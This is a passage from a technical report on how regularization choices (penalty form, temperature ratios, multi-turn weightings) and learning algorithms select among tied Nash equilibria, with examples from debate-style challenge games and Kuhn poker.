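Both other penalties and unequal temperatures can select another equilibrium. With a different strictly convex penalty, play approaches the optimal strategy that minimizes that penalty. This strategy can be the same as before or much less honest. Unequal temperatures select the same equilibrium as equal ones if they shrink in a fixed ratio, but a proposer whose temperature shrinks far faster than the critic's can end up completely honest.

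### Each penalty selects its own minimizer

Suppose the first player pays τf(x) and the second pays τg(y), where f and g are continuous and strictly convex. The proof for the KL penalty used no other property of KL divergence, so the same steps give

f(x_τ) + g(y_τ) ≤ f(x*) + g(y*) for every Nash equilibrium (x*, y*).

As τ goes to zero, x_τ therefore approaches the minimizer of f over the first player's optimal set, and y_τ approaches the minimizer of g over the second player's. The inequality that Weed uses for linear programs extends in the same way.

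Strict convexity guarantees a single minimizer. The sum of absolute differences from the reference is convex but not strictly convex, so it can have several. Suppose the proposer's reference puts 90% on honesty, 8% on a lie that survives a challenge and 2% on a lie that a challenge refutes. Optimal play moves the last 2% elsewhere, and the sum is the same whether it goes to honesty, the surviving lie or any mixture of the two.

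With two actions, the usual penalties select the same strategy. The optimal strategies form a range of probabilities, and a strictly convex penalty that is lowest at the reference increases as the probability moves away from the reference in either direction. The penalty therefore selects the reference if it is optimal, and otherwise the nearest end of the range. In the challenge game, a squared-distance penalty selects the lying rate min(p0, 1/4), as KL divergence does.

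With three actions, they can disagree. In the game with actions Top, Middle and Safe, the optimal strategies are (p, 2p, 1 − 3p) for p from 0 to 1/3. With a uniform reference, setting the derivative of each penalty to zero gives:

- **KL divergence, or entropy:** p = 1/(3 + 4^(1/3)), the 0.218 found earlier.
- **Squared distance:** (p − 1/3) + 2(2p − 1/3) − 3(2/3 − 3p) = 0, so 14p = 3 and p = 3/14, about 0.214.
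- **Reversed divergence, KL(reference||x):** this is a constant minus (log p + log 2p + log(1 − 3p))/3, so 2/p = 3/(1 − 3p) and p = 2/9, about 0.222.

These differences are tiny. With a reference of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), they grow a little, to 0.292, 0.279 and 0.300.

*The Curvature Shadow* finds similarly small variation in Kuhn poker across the Tsallis entropies, a family of measures of spread that includes ordinary entropy and, at index 2, is equivalent to squared distance from uniform. As the index goes from 0.5 to 5, the first player's rate of bluffing with a jack in the selected equilibrium ranges only from 0.197 to 0.205. According to the paper, changing the entropy also changes the target, so experimenters shouldn't count the difference as an error by the algorithm.

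The choice of penalty matters much more when optimal play has to remove an action that the reference plays often. In the earlier proposer example, the reference gives 36% to a clear honest claim, 60% to a muddled honest claim and 4% to a lie, and no optimal strategy uses the muddled claim. KL divergence rescales the other two in proportion, to 90% and 10%. Squared distance adds the same amount to each, which would give 66% and 34%. But no optimal strategy lies more than 25% of the time, so squared distance selects 75% and 25%, and the proposer lies two and a half times as often as with the KL penalty.

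Squared distance can also eliminate an action that some optimal strategies use, which KL divergence never does. With a reference of (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) in the three-action game, squared distance selects (1/3, 2/3, 0), which gives Safe zero probability, while the KL projection gives it about 7%.

### A penalty that is infinite at equilibrium

The reversed divergence is infinite for any strategy that never uses an action with positive probability in the reference. In the challenge game, the critic's only optimal strategy is never to challenge, so the right-hand side of the inequality above is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply, even though each player has only two actions.

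We can still find the limit directly. Let r be the probability that the critic's reference challenges. The critic chooses q to minimize

q(1 − 4p) − τ[r log q + (1 − r) log(1 − q)].

At low temperatures and lying rates below 1/4, the solution is approximately q = τr/(1 − 4p). With the ordinary KL penalty, challenges at such lying rates become exponentially rare, but here they fall only in proportion to τ. The ratio 4q/τ, which determines how strongly the proposer avoids lying, therefore approaches 4r/(1 − 4p) instead of zero. Setting the derivative of the proposer's penalized payoff to zero then gives

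p0/p − (1 − p0)/(1 − p) = 4r/(1 − 4p).

| Proposer's reference lying rate | Limit with KL(x‖reference) | Limit with KL(reference‖x), r = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 25% | 11.6% |

The reversed penalty leads to less lying in both rows, but not to complete honesty, because the proposer's penalty for never lying is infinite. The critic's reference now affects the proposer's limit too. If that reference challenges only 1% of the time, the lying rate in the first row is 9.4% instead of 3.1%.

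Language-model researchers have tried both directions of the divergence. Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, added different penalties to a self-play method in which a model competes against itself for the approval of a preference model. They proved that the penalized game has a unique equilibrium for a general class of convex penalties. (They call the usual penalty in this report's theorem, KL(x||reference), "reverse KL" and the other direction "forward KL".)

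In Tang and colleagues' experiments with Mistral-7B and LLaMA-8B, more forward KL made responses shorter, while reverse KL raised the raw win rate. A combination worked best for Mistral-7B, whose length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark rose from 28.5% to 35.4% with tuned penalties. So the form of the penalty affects trained models. But they didn't shrink the penalty toward zero or study tied equilibria, so we can't infer from their results which equilibrium each penalty selects.

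### Maximum entropy depends on how strategies are listed

Suppose an honest answer and a lie earn the proposer the same payoff whatever the critic does. The maximum-entropy equilibrium plays each half the time. If we list 99 wordings of the lie as separate strategies, maximum entropy gives each of the 100 entries a probability of 1%, so the proposer is honest 1% of the time. Listing 99 wordings of the honest answer and one of the lie would make the proposer honest 99% of the time.

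In the challenge game, the 25% cap on lying limits this effect. With k wordings of the truth, m wordings of the lie and a uniform reference, the selected lying rate is the smaller of m/(k + m) and 1/4. Extra wordings of the truth can still lower the rate, which is 10% with nine wordings of the truth and one of the lie.

This comes from the uniform reference, not from the KL penalty itself. Group the strategies by meaning, and let X_g and R_g be the total probabilities that x and the reference r give to group g. Then

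KL(x||r) = KL(X||R) + the sum over g of X_g × KL(x within g || r within g).

If the wordings in a group have the same payoffs, the player can use them in their reference proportions. This makes the second term zero, so only the group totals matter. Dividing a lie's reference probability among 99 wordings therefore has no effect, but giving each wording the original lie's full probability changes the result.

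A language model's reference policy assigns probabilities to texts, so the relevant number is the total probability of all texts that express a given lie. The number of wordings matters only if it changes that total.

The equilibrium that squared distance selects depends on how many wordings a claim is listed under, even when the claim's total probability stays fixed. In the example with the muddled claim, if we divide the clear honest claim's 36% among nine wordings with 4% each, squared distance spreads the muddled claim's 60% equally over the lie and the nine honest wordings. The lie gains 6 percentage points and ends at 10%, compared with 25% when there was a single honest wording. The KL penalty selects 10% in both cases.

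### When duplicates leave the maximum-entropy equilibrium unchanged

Balduzzi and colleagues claimed that their maximum-entropy method for rating AI agents is unaffected by redundant copies. In their example, three agents beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and each has probability 1/3 in equilibrium. If a second copy of one agent joins, the two copies get 1/6 each and the other two agents keep 1/3 each.

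Their proof shows that equilibria with and without the copy correspond. Dividing the original agent's probability between the copies gives an equilibrium of the larger game, and adding the copies' probabilities gives an equilibrium of the smaller one. But it doesn't show that the maximum-entropy equilibrium stays the same. If the copied agent has probability w, dividing w equally between two copies adds w log 2 to the entropy, so copying an agent favors equilibria that give it more probability.

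A small example shows that the claim can fail. The entries are the log-odds that the row agent beats the column agent.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| C | −1 | −2 | 0 |

A and B are evenly matched. A beats C about 73% of the time, and B beats C about 88% of the time. Every mixture of A and B is optimal, and the maximum-entropy mixture uses each half the time. If a second copy of B is added, the maximum-entropy mixture uses A and each copy of B a third of the time, so B's total share rises from 1/2 to 2/3. C's rating, which is its expected log-odds against the equilibrium mixture, falls from −1.5 to about −1.67, even though the second copy adds no information about C.

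The claim does hold if the copied strategy has the same probability in every equilibrium, since w log 2 is then constant. This covers every game with a unique equilibrium before the copying, including the rock-paper-scissors example. It also covers a duplicated-action game that Leal tested, in which the two copies together always have probability 1/2 and the maximum-entropy equilibrium gives each 1/4. Ratings based on noisy data will usually have a unique equilibrium, so the claim is mostly safe for the purpose Balduzzi and colleagues had in mind. It can fail when there are ties, which is when equilibrium selection matters.

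### Selecting an equilibrium that ignores copies

Copies matter in practice to evaluators of language models because, on a public leaderboard, anyone can submit many similar prompts that favor a particular model. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) treats evaluation as a three-player game. One player chooses a prompt, and the other two each choose a model to answer it. The prompt player earns more when the prompt separates the two models more clearly.

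This game isn't zero-sum, and its equilibria aren't interchangeable. Liu and colleagues selected one by following the KL-penalized equilibrium as the temperature falls. They observed that a uniform reference over one ordinary action and b copies of another gives the copied action a total probability of b/(1 + b). They replaced it with a reference that gives each group of copies the same total probability. To find the groups, they measured how much two actions' payoffs differ on average over the other players' choices. Actions with identical payoffs are copies, and actions with similar payoffs are partial copies.

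Liu and colleagues tested the method on 500 prompts and 17 language models, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. They then added up to 500 redundant prompts chosen to make Gemini 1.5 Pro look bad. Its Elo ranking, which depends on average performance, had fallen considerably after 250 additions, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking throughout. When they used ordinary entropy instead, the redundant prompts did affect the equilibrium rankings. They caution that the judge may favor its own answers, so the experiment is better evidence about robustness to redundant prompts than about which model is best.

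Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, avoided selecting an equilibrium. They rate a strategy by how much a player would gain or lose by switching to it from a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint plan that no player can improve on by committing to a single strategy in advance. Their method minimizes the largest gain from switching, then the next largest, and so on. Several equilibria can remain, but they all give the same ratings, and adding copies of a strategy doesn't change them. This works well for rankings, but debate training has to produce a strategy, and ratings alone can't determine how often the proposer lies.

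However, *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that a method unaffected by copied tasks cannot give important tasks more weight. If 99 users ask for help with the same problem, the repetition may be useful information about what people need.

For debate, grouping strategies by payoff has a more basic limitation, because payoffs don't always distinguish true claims from false ones. If a lie and the honest answer earn the same payoff against every reply, the method of Liu and colleagues treats them as copies and doesn't determine how to divide probability between them. In the challenge game, honesty and lying have different payoffs when the critic challenges, so they form separate groups. The method gives lying a reference probability of 1/2, however many wordings it has, and the selected lying rate is 25%.

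### Different temperatures for the two players

Now let the proposer's temperature be σ and the critic's be τ. The comparison of equilibria gives

σ KL(x||x0) + τ KL(y||y0) ≤ σ KL(x*||x0) + τ KL(y*||y0).

If σ is a fixed multiple of τ, dividing by τ leaves each player's divergence multiplied by a positive constant. The constant doesn't change the divergence's minimizer, so both players approach the same projections as before. The same holds if the ratio σ/τ varies but stays between two positive bounds.

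If σ shrinks much faster than τ, the proposer's terms disappear after the division. The inequality then shows only that the critic approaches its own projection. The proposer still approaches the optimal set, but the theorem no longer determines where in that set it ends up.

The challenge game shows what can happen. Suppose the proposer's reference lies 10% of the time and the critic's reference is uniform. The softmax equations are

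log(p/(1 − p)) = log(1/9) − 4q/σ

q/(1 − q) = exp(−(1 − 4p)/τ).

Let σ = exp(−a/τ) for some positive number a. When q is small, the two equations combine to give

4q/σ ≈ 4 exp((a − 1 + 4p)/τ).

This ratio measures the pressure on the proposer not to lie. As τ goes to zero, it explodes if p stays above (1 − a)/4 and vanishes if p stays below. There are three cases:

- **a below 0.6:** at the reference rate of 10%, 1 − 4p is 0.6, so the pressure vanishes and the lying rate stays at 10%.
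- **a between 0.6 and 1:** at 10% the pressure would explode, but at complete honesty it would vanish. The lying rate settles between them, at (1 − a)/4.
- **a above 1:** the pressure explodes even when the proposer is almost completely honest, so the lying rate goes to zero.

The limiting lying rate is 10% at the boundary a = 0.6, 5% at a = 0.8, and 0 at the other boundary, a = 1.

The critic's remaining challenges explain these results. With equal temperatures, the challenges disappear too quickly to affect a proposer that starts at 10%. A proposer with a much lower temperature responds to much smaller losses, so even very rare challenges make it more honest. But the critic loses more by challenging a more honest proposer, so it challenges less. In the middle case, these two effects balance.

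Only an extreme difference in temperatures changes the limit. If σ is τ², or even τ¹⁰, the challenges still disappear faster than σ, and the lying rate returns to 10%. At a fixed positive temperature, however, a moderate difference can have a large effect. The next table keeps the critic's temperature at 0.1 and lowers only the proposer's.

| Proposer's temperature | Lying rate | Challenge rate |
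|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.3% | 0.19% |
| 0.01 | 7.3% | 0.085% |
| 0.001 | 4.1% | 0.024% |
| 0.0001 | 0.9% | 0.006% |

In the last row, the critic challenges only about once in 16,000 debates, yet the proposer lies less than a tenth as often as its reference does.

The order of the limits matters for the same reason. If the proposer's temperature goes to zero first, the proposer gives an exact best reply to a critic who sometimes challenges, so it is completely honest whatever its reference. It stays honest when the critic's temperature then goes to zero. Trembling-hand perfect equilibrium also selects complete honesty. If the critic's temperature goes to zero first, the critic stops challenging a proposer who lies 10% of the time, and the proposer keeps lying at that rate.

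A developer could try to use this by giving the proposer a much weaker penalty than the critic. But a proposer with a very low temperature also responds to tiny errors in the judge's rewards. Suppose an accepted lie earns 0.01 more than an accepted truth, and the critic's temperature is 0.1. As the proposer's temperature goes to zero, its lying rate rises until the critic challenges about 0.25% of the time, which cancels the extra reward. The critic challenges that often only if the proposer lies about 10% of the time, so a bias of 0.01 raises the lying rate from zero to about 10%, even if the proposer's reference almost never lies.

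## What changes when the game has several turns?

In a game with several turns, a player can depart from the reference at every decision, so the selected equilibrium depends on how the total penalty weights each decision. In the poker game below, with the same uniform reference, three reasonable weightings select bluffing rates of about 20%, 22% and 25%.

### Kuhn poker

Harold Kuhn's 1950 game uses a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card, and the third card stays hidden. Player 1 checks or bets one more chip. After a bet, player 2 folds or calls. After a check, player 2 checks or bets, and if player 2 bets, player 1 folds or calls. If a player folds, the other takes the pot. Otherwise the higher card wins, for a gain of 1 chip if nobody bet and 2 if somebody called.

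Player 2 has only one optimal strategy. With a king, player 2 always bets or calls. With a queen, player 2 always checks after a check, and calls a bet a third of the time. With a jack, player 2 always folds to a bet, and bluffs a third of the time after a check.

Player 1 has a family of optimal strategies, one for each number c from 0 to 1/3:

- With a jack, bet with probability c. This is a bluff, since a jack loses if player 2 calls. After a check, fold to a bet.
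- With a king, bet with probability 3c. After a check, call any bet.
- With a queen, always check, then call a bet with probability c + 1/3.

Player 1 bets a king with probability 3c and a jack with probability c, which keeps player 2 indifferent between calling and folding with a queen. Calling instead of folding gains 3 chips against a jack and loses 1 against a king, so player 1 must bet kings three times as often as jacks. After checking a queen, player 1 calls a bet with probability c + 1/3 to discourage player 2 from bluffing with a jack. If player 1 bets kings more often, fewer of the checked hands are kings, so player 1 must call more often with a queen.

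The value of the game is −1/18 for player 1. Against player 2's optimal strategy, player 1 loses 1 chip on average with a jack, loses 1/3 with a queen and wins 7/6 with a king. These add up to −1/6, and each card is equally likely, so the average is −1/18.

At c = 0 player 1 never bluffs, so this equilibrium is the natural parallel to an honest proposer. But to stay optimal, a player 1 who stops bluffing must also stop betting kings, while honesty in the challenge game requires no other change in play.

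### Three weightings

Player 1 has six decisions. The table shows how often play reaches each one, given player 1's card, when player 2 plays optimally. The "own reach" column counts only player 1's earlier choices, as if player 2 always bet after a check.

| Decision | Optimal play | Own reach | Actual reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack, first move | Bet with probability c | 1 | 1 |
| Queen, first move | Check | 1 | 1 |
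| King, first move | Bet with probability 3c | 1 | 1 |
| Jack, facing a bet | Fold | 1 − c | (1 − c)/2 |
| Queen, facing a bet | Call with probability c + 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| King, facing a bet | Call | 1 − 3c | (1 − 3c)/6 |

Suppose the reference gives each of the two options probability 1/2. If player 1 chooses one option with probability p, the KL penalty for that decision is log 2 − H(p), where H(p) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities p and 1 − p. The derivative of this penalty is the log-odds L(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). When player 1 always chooses the same option, the entropy is zero and the penalty is log 2.

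**Equal weight on every decision.** The three decisions with only one optimal action add a constant 3 log 2, so the selected c maximizes H(c) + H(3c) + H(c + 1/3). Setting the derivative to zero gives

L(c) + 3L(3c) + L(c + 1/3) = 0,

and c is about 0.201. Leal uses this weighting to define the maximum-entropy equilibrium of Kuhn poker.

**Weight by actual reach.** The queen's call now has weight 2/3. The forced fold with a jack costs (1 − c)/2 × log 2, and the forced call with a king costs (1 − 3c)/6 × log 2. Both costs fall as c rises, at a combined rate of (1/2 + 3/6) log 2 = log 2. The condition becomes

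L(c) + 3L(3c) + (2/3)L(c + 1/3) = log 2,

and c is about 0.216.

**Weight by own reach.** The two forced decisions have weights 1 − c and 1 − 3c, so their combined cost falls at a rate of 4 log 2. The condition is

L(c) + 3L(3c) + L(c + 1/3) = 4 log 2,

and c is about 0.254.

The log 2 terms come from a difference between KL and entropy that doesn't exist in a one-turn game. With several decisions, the KL penalty is log 2 times the expected number of decisions, minus the entropy, and player 1 can influence that number. A bet ends player 1's part in the hand, while a check may lead to a fold or call that departs completely from the reference. The penalty therefore favors betting, including bluffing.

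For a uniform reference, Leal lists 0.201 as the maximum-entropy equilibrium and 0.216 as the prediction from reach-weighted KL. These are different quantities, and we can treat them as interchangeable only when the weights are fixed.

None of the three weightings selects c = 0, because L(c) goes to minus infinity as c approaches zero, so a little bluffing always reduces the penalty. This holds even if the reference rarely bluffs. If the reference bluffs with a jack only 1% of the time but chooses evenly at the other decisions, the limit with equal weights bluffs about 11% of the time. The proposer in the challenge game never lies more than its reference, but the player here can bluff more because optimal play ties bluffs to bets with a king, and the reference bets half its kings.

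### The matrix-game theorem covers own reach

Any game with several turns becomes a matrix game if each player chooses a complete plan in advance. In Kuhn poker, player 1 has six two-way decisions and so 64 plans. Many are duplicates, because a plan that bets with a jack also specifies what to do after checking with it, which never comes up. Merging the duplicates leaves 27 plans, with three options for each card: bet, check and fold to a bet, or check and call a bet.

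The theorem for matrix games applies to either list, but the uniform reference bets at a different rate in each. The uniform reference over all 64 plans bets with each card half the time, like the reference above, and the limit is 0.254. The one over the 27 merged plans bets only a third of the time, and the limit is 0.201. Which equilibrium has maximum entropy again depends on how we list the strategies.

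Ling, Fang and Kolter proved a general version of the second result in *What Game Are We Playing?* (2018). They regularized with dilated entropy, which weights the entropy at each decision by the probability that the player's own earlier actions lead there, and showed that the solution gives exactly the same behavior as the quantal response equilibrium over merged plans. This matters for computation because the number of plans soon becomes unmanageable. In their one-card poker game, each player has 2^26 plans, or about 67 million.

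In Kuhn poker, own-reach entropy and equal-weight entropy both give 0.201, because player 1's own reach is 1 at all three decisions where player 1 randomizes. The two can differ in other games.

### When each player's cost depends on the other's play

When the KL cost at each decision is weighted by the actual probability of reaching it, player 1's cost depends on player 2's strategy, because player 2's bets determine how often player 1 must choose between folding and calling. The earlier proof of the theorem assumed no such dependence, so it doesn't apply here.

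Write u(x, y) for the payoff, C1(x, y) for player 1's KL cost and C2(x, y) for player 2's. At temperature τ, player 1 maximizes u − τC1 and player 2 minimizes u + τC2. Let (x_τ, y_τ) be an equilibrium of this game, and let x and y be any optimal strategies of the original one. Neither player gains by switching to them, so

u(x, y_τ) − τC1(x, y_τ) ≤ u(x_τ, y_τ) − τC1(x_τ, y_τ)

u(x_τ, y_τ) + τC2(x_τ, y_τ) ≤ u(x_τ, y) + τC2(x_τ, y).

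Add the two inequalities. The payoff u(x_τ, y_τ) cancels, and u(x, y_τ) ≥ v ≥ u(x_τ, y) as before, because x and y are optimal. Removing these payoffs and dividing by τ leaves

C1(x_τ, y_τ) + C2(x_τ, y_τ) ≤ C1(x, y_τ) + C2(x_τ, y).

Now let τ go to zero along a sequence in which the strategies converge to some pair (x̄, ȳ). This pair is a Nash equilibrium of the original game. The costs are continuous when the references have full support, so the inequality also holds in the limit. Setting y = ȳ cancels C2, and setting x = x̄ cancels C1:

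C1(x̄, ȳ) ≤ C1(x, ȳ) for every optimal x

C2(x̄, ȳ) ≤ C2(x̄, y) for every optimal y.

The limit is therefore an equilibrium of a second game, in which each player chooses among their optimal strategies for the first game to minimize their own KL penalty. If each player's penalty depends only on their own strategy, the limit is given by the two separate projections in the earlier theorem.

When the game has several turns, one player's reference can affect the other player's limit. The second game isn't necessarily zero-sum, so it may have several equilibria, and the derivation doesn't determine which one the limit reaches. This problem doesn't arise in Kuhn poker because player 2 has only one optimal strategy. Player 1 then minimizes C1 against that strategy, which gives 0.216.

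Many algorithms use a slightly different objective. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) subtracts a player's own penalty from the reward and adds the opponent's, which keeps the penalized game zero-sum. Adding the opponent's penalty makes no difference in a one-turn game, because a player can't affect it. With several turns, a player can gain by leading the opponent to decisions where the opponent must depart far from the reference.

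The derivation still works if C1 − C2 replaces player 1's cost and C2 − C1 replaces player 2's. In Kuhn poker, when c is higher, player 2 more often reaches decisions where they randomize, which lowers player 2's penalty. Player 1 therefore bluffs a little less. The right-hand side of the condition drops from log 2 to log 2 − H(1/3)/2, and c falls from 0.216 to about 0.210.

This version has a theoretical advantage because the second game is also zero-sum. That game's equilibria are therefore interchangeable and can differ only at decisions that play never reaches.

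*Entropy-Regularized Stochastic Games* (Savas, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2019) uses the same zero-sum form with entropy in place of KL. Both players in these games see the current state, so we can work backward from the last stage, treating each stage as a one-shot game whose payoffs include the value of later stages. Hidden cards prevent this simple recursion in poker. If we apply the paper's objective to Kuhn poker anyway, the limit is about 0.195.

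All these values come from the same 50–50 reference or from entropy, and each gives an exact Nash equilibrium. A paper that reports "the" maximum-entropy equilibrium of a game with several turns therefore needs to specify the weights.

### Agent quantal response equilibrium

McKelvey and Palfrey (1998), in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, extended their model of noisy choice to games with several turns by treating each decision as if a separate agent made it. Each agent chooses by softmax over the expected payoffs of its available actions, given that play has reached that decision. The result generally differs from the quantal response equilibrium over complete plans, as Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*.

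We can calculate its limit in Kuhn poker directly. At a low temperature τ, player 2 calls with a queen with probability 1/3 + aτ and bluffs with a jack with probability 1/3 + bτ, for some numbers a and b. Player 1's payoff advantages are then approximately:

- −(3/2)aτ for betting a jack instead of checking
- (1/2)(a − b)τ for betting a king instead of checking
- (9/4)bτ for calling with a queen instead of folding.

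Dividing each advantage by τ gives the log-odds L(c), L(3c) and L(c + 1/3). Eliminating a and b leaves

L(c) + 3L(3c) + (2/3)L(c + 1/3) = 0,

so c is about 0.202. This is the condition for actual reach without the log 2. An agent who decides whether to bet a jack considers only the chips at stake, and not the KL cost that another agent will pay later for folding.

*Computing sequential equilibria using agent quantal response equilibria* (2010) states that every limit of agent quantal response equilibria is a sequential equilibrium. Unlike a Nash equilibrium, a sequential equilibrium requires players to have consistent beliefs about the hidden information at every decision and to act optimally given those beliefs, even at decisions that play never reaches.

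The requirement doesn't single out one equilibrium of Kuhn poker, because every member of the family is a sequential equilibrium. Even at c = 0, where player 1 never bets, player 2 can believe that an unexpected bet comes from a king three times out of four, which justifies calling with a queen a third of the time. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that the softmax version selects a unique sequential equilibrium in generic games, but this result doesn't cover Kuhn poker, which isn't generic.

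McKelvey and Palfrey also found that their model violates the invariance principle, under which people should play two games the same way if the games differ only in inessential details of presentation. They regarded this as a merit because the model's predictions matched some experiments in which people did play such games differently. Because of this violation, splitting one decision into two can change which equilibrium the limit selects, even if it doesn't change what any player can achieve.

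### Removing the opponent

Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025) proved a single-agent version of the actual-reach rule in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. With finitely many states and actions, the regularized policy approaches the optimal policy with the smallest KL penalty, where each state is weighted by how often the policy visits it, with later visits discounted.

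Such a policy doesn't simply keep the reference odds between tied actions. Suppose two actions earn the same reward, but the first leads to states where every action is equally good and the second leads to states where only one action is right. The second requires more KL divergence from the reference policy later, so the limit shifts probability toward the first, relative to the reference odds.

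In a three-state example with two actions and a uniform reference, Jhaveri and colleagues' estimated policy collapsed onto one of two optimal actions. The exact limit gives both actions positive probability. With their discount factor of 0.9, the future KL penalties of the two actions can differ by at most 9 log 2, so the odds between them are at most 2^9, or 512 to 1.

A method called temperature decoupling preserves the reference policy's odds between optimal actions. The agent estimates the value of each action at a temperature σ but chooses actions at a higher temperature τ, and σ/τ goes to zero. Future KL penalties then have a negligible effect on its choice, so the limiting policy in each state is the reference policy conditioned on the optimal actions. In the three-state example, this policy plays both optimal actions equally often.

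Kuhn poker shows why these results don't carry over to games. If player 2's optimal strategy is fixed, player 1 faces a single-agent problem in which betting and checking a jack have the same expected payoff, whatever player 1 does with a king. Checking leads to a forced fold half the time, which adds an average regularization penalty of (1/2) log 2, so the odds of bluffing are √2 to 1. Player 1 therefore bluffs with a jack 59% of the time under the ordinary limit, compared with 50% under temperature decoupling. Both rates are well above 1/3, the highest in any equilibrium, and if player 2 could respond, it would exploit them by calling more often.

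### Debates with unused rebuttals

The weighting matters most in a debate when the critic stops challenging, because the proposer then never has to defend a claim. Suppose an honest proposer in the challenge game must answer a challenge with either a clear or a confused rebuttal. A confused rebuttal fails to convince the judge that the challenge was unfounded, so the judge declares a draw.

| | Critic accepts | Critic challenges |
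|---|---|---|
| Honest, clear rebuttal | 0 | +1 |
| Honest, confused rebuttal | 0 | 0 |
| Lie | 0 | −3 |

If the proposer lies with probability p, and gives a clear rebuttal with probability g when it doesn't lie, its average payoff from a challenge is (1 − p)g − 3p. The proposer's strategy is optimal whenever this payoff is at least zero. The critic's only optimal strategy is again never to challenge.

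Suppose the reference gives clear and confused rebuttals equally often, and let q be the probability of a challenge. With the own-reach weighting, the proposer incurs the full penalty for improving its rebuttals but benefits only when challenged, so the odds of a clear rebuttal are exp(q/τ). With the actual-reach weighting, q multiplies both the benefit and the penalty, so it cancels and the odds are exp(1/τ).

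*A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) distinguishes two measures of an action's payoff. A Q-value is the expected payoff once play has reached a decision. A counterfactual value multiplies this by the probability that chance and the opponent allow play to reach that decision. If an algorithm uses counterfactual values but doesn't reduce the penalty for departing from the reference strategy by the same factor, its replies to moves the opponent rarely makes stay close to that strategy.

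The limits for the rebuttal game are:

| Reference lying rate | Weighting | Selected lying rate | Clear rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Own reach | 10% | 50% |
| 10% | Actual reach | 10% | 100% |
| 50% | Own reach | 17% | 61% |
| 50% | Actual reach | 25% | 100% |

With a reference that lies 10% of the time, the weighting affects only how well the proposer would defend a true claim, not how often it lies. Under actual reach, the rebuttals have zero weight in the limit, so the game of KL costs doesn't determine them. The softmax odds determine them instead, because those odds favor the clear rebuttal at every positive temperature.

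When the reference lies half the time, better rebuttals lead to more lying. If the proposer defends true claims well, the critic loses more by challenging them, so the proposer can lie up to 25% of the time before the critic gains by challenging. A proposer who often gives confused rebuttals has to lie less to deter challenges.

The actual-reach results assume the proposer learns from challenges, however rare. With the 10% reference and a temperature of 0.05, the critic challenges at most about 6 times in a million debates once the rebuttals are clear. A training run of 10,000 debates would probably contain no challenges, so the proposer would get no direct practice at rebuttals. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar deal with this by requiring players to explore, which gives every decision some minimum chance of occurring. Without something similar, a model could finish debate training with nearly the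 same rebuttals it started with, and a user who questioned a true answer might get a confused defense of it.

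## Do learning algorithms reach the equilibrium the limit predicts?

Some learning algorithms reach the predicted equilibrium, depending on what happens to the reference policy during training. An algorithm approaches the KL projection if it keeps its reference fixed and lowers the temperature slowly enough. Repeatedly resetting the reference also leads to the projection in some games, but in the challenge game it produces a strategy with less lying than the projection. Algorithms that average over past play usually don't reach the projection.

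### Three ways to update a strategy

Magnetic mirror descent, the algorithm that Sokota and colleagues introduced, keeps the reference fixed. In each round, a player works out u_i, the payoff that action i would earn against the opponent's current strategy. The player then changes each probability x_i to

new x_i = (x_i × r_i^(ητ) × exp(η u_i))^(1/(1+ητ)) / Z.

Here r is the reference, τ is the temperature, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The step size η controls how far each update moves the strategy. Each update shifts probability toward actions with higher payoffs and pulls the strategy a little toward the reference. If the strategy stops changing, the formula reduces to the softmax equation for the regularized equilibrium, x_i = r_i exp(u_i/τ)/Z, with a different Z.

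Sokota and colleagues proved that the players converge to that equilibrium if η is at most τ/L², where L is the largest payoff in absolute value. Each update then divides a bound on their divergence from it by 1+ητ. In the challenge game L is 3, so reducing the bound by a factor of 2.7 takes about 900 updates at temperature 0.1 and about 90,000 at temperature 0.01. A developer who runs the algorithm long enough at each of a series of falling temperatures will therefore approach the KL projection, but the number of updates needed grows with the square of 1/τ.

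Regularized Nash dynamics (R-NaD) uses the same update but periodically resets the reference to the current strategy. Once the players reach a Nash equilibrium, a reset leaves them there, because the penalty is zero and neither can gain by changing strategy. The algorithm can therefore find an exact equilibrium without lowering the temperature. Perolat and colleagues introduced the resets, and DeepMind later used the method to train DeepNash, which plays the board game Stratego.

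CFR+, a standard algorithm for solving poker, has no reference policy. It keeps a running total of each action's regret, which is how much more the player would have earned by choosing that action instead of following the current strategy. It resets negative totals to zero and plays each action in proportion to its total. It outputs an average of all the strategies it has played, weighting later ones more. *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret-Matching Algorithms in Games* (2023) shows why the averaging matters: the strategies themselves can cycle around the set of equilibria without settling. It also proves that a modified version of the algorithm converges to a single point.

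A regret-based algorithm can also have a reference policy. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) adds a KL penalty toward a policy that imitates human players and proves convergence to an equilibrium of the penalized game. The comparison below therefore covers only particular algorithms and doesn't show what every regret-based method would do.

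### Leal's June experiments

Luis Leal compared these algorithms in three papers in 2026. The June paper, *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, uses six small games in which Leal could calculate every equilibrium. All the algorithms started from uniform strategies and used exact payoffs, with no sampling. Each number in the table is a probability that identifies one equilibrium of the corresponding game.

| Game | Maximum entropy | R-NaD | CFR+ |
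|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies with one safe action | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Matching pennies with two safe actions | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Duplicated action | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Top, Middle and Safe | 0.218 | 0.218 | 0.275 |
| Two-dimensional set of equilibria | 0.161 | 0.162 | 0.246 |
| Kuhn poker (bluffing rate) | 0.201 | 0.180 | 0.068 |

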